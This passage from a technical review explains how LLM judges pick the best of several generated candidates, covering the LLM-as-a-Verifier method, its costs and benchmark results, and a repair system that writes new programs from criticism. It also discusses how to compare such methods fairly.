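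LLM-as-a-Verifier, the method of Kwok and colleagues, uses these averages. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the same correct and incorrect attempts at a database task 100 times. The ordinary judge preferred the correct attempt 12 times and tied the other 88, so breaking ties at random would have made it right about 56% of the time. Averaging over the same five ratings increased the correct choices to 69, and using a 20-level scale increased them to 77. However, the averaged ratings on the five-point scale also favored the wrong attempt 31 times, which the ordinary judge never did because it tied instead.

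The full method averages each candidate's scores over eight repeated judgments and three criteria. For coding tasks, the criteria are whether the attempt meets the requirements, whether its output is in the right form, and whether the logs show errors. The method then turns each pair of average scores into a probability that one candidate is better and runs a tournament.

The method needs no training or labelled examples, but it makes many model calls. Each comparison takes 24 judgments, so comparing every pair among five candidates would take 240. To reduce the number of comparisons in larger pools, the tournament first compares each candidate with two others, then compares every candidate with the few that did best. For 20 candidates and five leaders, this takes at most 105 comparisons instead of 190. In a test on Terminal-Bench V2 with 20 candidates per task, this shortcut scored 66.3%,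 comparing every pair scored 67.4%, and a single attempt scored 52.6%.

The method also requires access to the probabilities of the model's ratings, which the public interfaces of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 don't provide. As a workaround, Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write an analysis of each pair, then gave that analysis to Gemini 2.5 Flash for scoring. With one judgment per pair, this chose the better attempt 80.1% of the time, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own ratings.

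The next table shows how well the method selects. The LiveCodeBench results are from Tomihari and Ichikawa, who ran the method on pools of five programs, using the same model as generator and verifier. HMMT is a mathematics tournament run by Harvard and MIT students.

| Benchmark | Baseline | LLM-as-a-Verifier | Ceiling | Net capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, Gemma 4 31B | 83.2% | 87.6% | 88.9% | 77% |
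| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-32B | 78.1% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 31% |
| Terminal-Bench V2, GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| SWE-bench Verified, three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 23.5% | 33.0% | not given | – |
| AIME | 71.5% | 90.0% | not given | – |
| HMMT | 52.0% | 73.3% | not given | – |

The three largest gains have no known ceiling. The 21.3-point gain on HMMT would be a net capture of 76% if the ceiling were 80%, but 50% if it were 95%. The comparison also leaves out majority voting, which needs no verifier calls and often works well on contest problems with short answers. An earlier method that also compares candidates in pairs reached the same 73.3% on HMMT with a larger verification budget.

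On Terminal-Bench V2, the verifier was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model than the GPT-5.5 that generated the candidates, so a verifier can help even when it is weaker than the generator. The evidence is thin, though, because the benchmark has 89 tasks and the verifier gained three out of a possible eight. Kwok and colleagues also used Terminal-Bench attempts with known outcomes to study the method's settings, so the results there may somewhat overstate how well it works.

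Tomihari and Ichikawa tested the method on eight benchmarks with both models. It beat the first candidate in 11 of the 16 cases, tied in two and did slightly worse in three. All three losses were with Gemma, on benchmarks where its first candidate was already right at least 82% of the time.

### Using criticism to write new candidates

A verifier that finds a specific fault in a program provides more information than a score alone. Tomihari and Ichikawa's system uses that information to write new candidates. Before looking at any candidate, the system lists what a correct solution must do. The model then judges whether each program meets each requirement, violates it, or whether this is unclear. It must cite evidence from the program or its public tests.

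If no program scores at least 0.5 overall, or if three or more judgments on required points are unclear, the system writes the two repairs and the fresh attempt described earlier. Each new program must compile, pass the public tests and differ from the existing ones. The model then compares the new programs that meet these conditions with the original winner.

On LiveCodeBench, the system solved 14 more problems than LLM-as-a-Verifier with Gemma and 10 more with Qwen. With Gemma, the whole gain came from problems whose original pools contained no correct program. The system solved four fewer problems where only some of the original programs were correct. It drops the four losing programs before the final comparison, so it cannot return a correct one among them. Across both models and all eight benchmarks, the system beat LLM-as-a-Verifier in nine cases, tied in four and lost in three.

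The bound on selectors applies to the pool from which the system makes its final choice. Here that pool includes the new programs, so solving such problems doesn't contradict the bound. With Gemma, the 18 problems recovered this way raise the ceiling from 938 problems to at least 956. The system solved 938, so its net capture on the enlarged pools is at most 77%, about the same as LLM-as-a-Verifier achieved on the original pools.

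The new programs solved 15% of the problems on which all of Gemma's original programs had failed, but the experiment doesn't show whether the criticism helped or whether any extra attempts would have done as well. A model can fail five times on a problem it sometimes solves. If its success rate is 5%, five samples all fail 77% of the time, and three fresh samples would include a correct program 14% of the time.

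A fair test would take the problems that triggered a repair and spend the same number of tokens on fresh programs written without the criticism, with the same filter and final comparison. Matching the number of programs isn't enough, because the system allowed 8,192 tokens for each program written during a repair and only 4,096 for each original one. The budget also has to include the tokens spent on criticism, so the fresh-sample version could use them to write more programs.

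With Gemma on LiveCodeBench, the system took 109 seconds per problem after the initial generation and LLM-as-a-Verifier took 156, but Tomihari and Ichikawa warn that the runs differed in batching, caching and parallel processing, so the times aren't directly comparable. A comparison at equal compute should also include a selector that returns the first program to pass the public tests, which worked well in Hu's experiment without any calls to a model judge.
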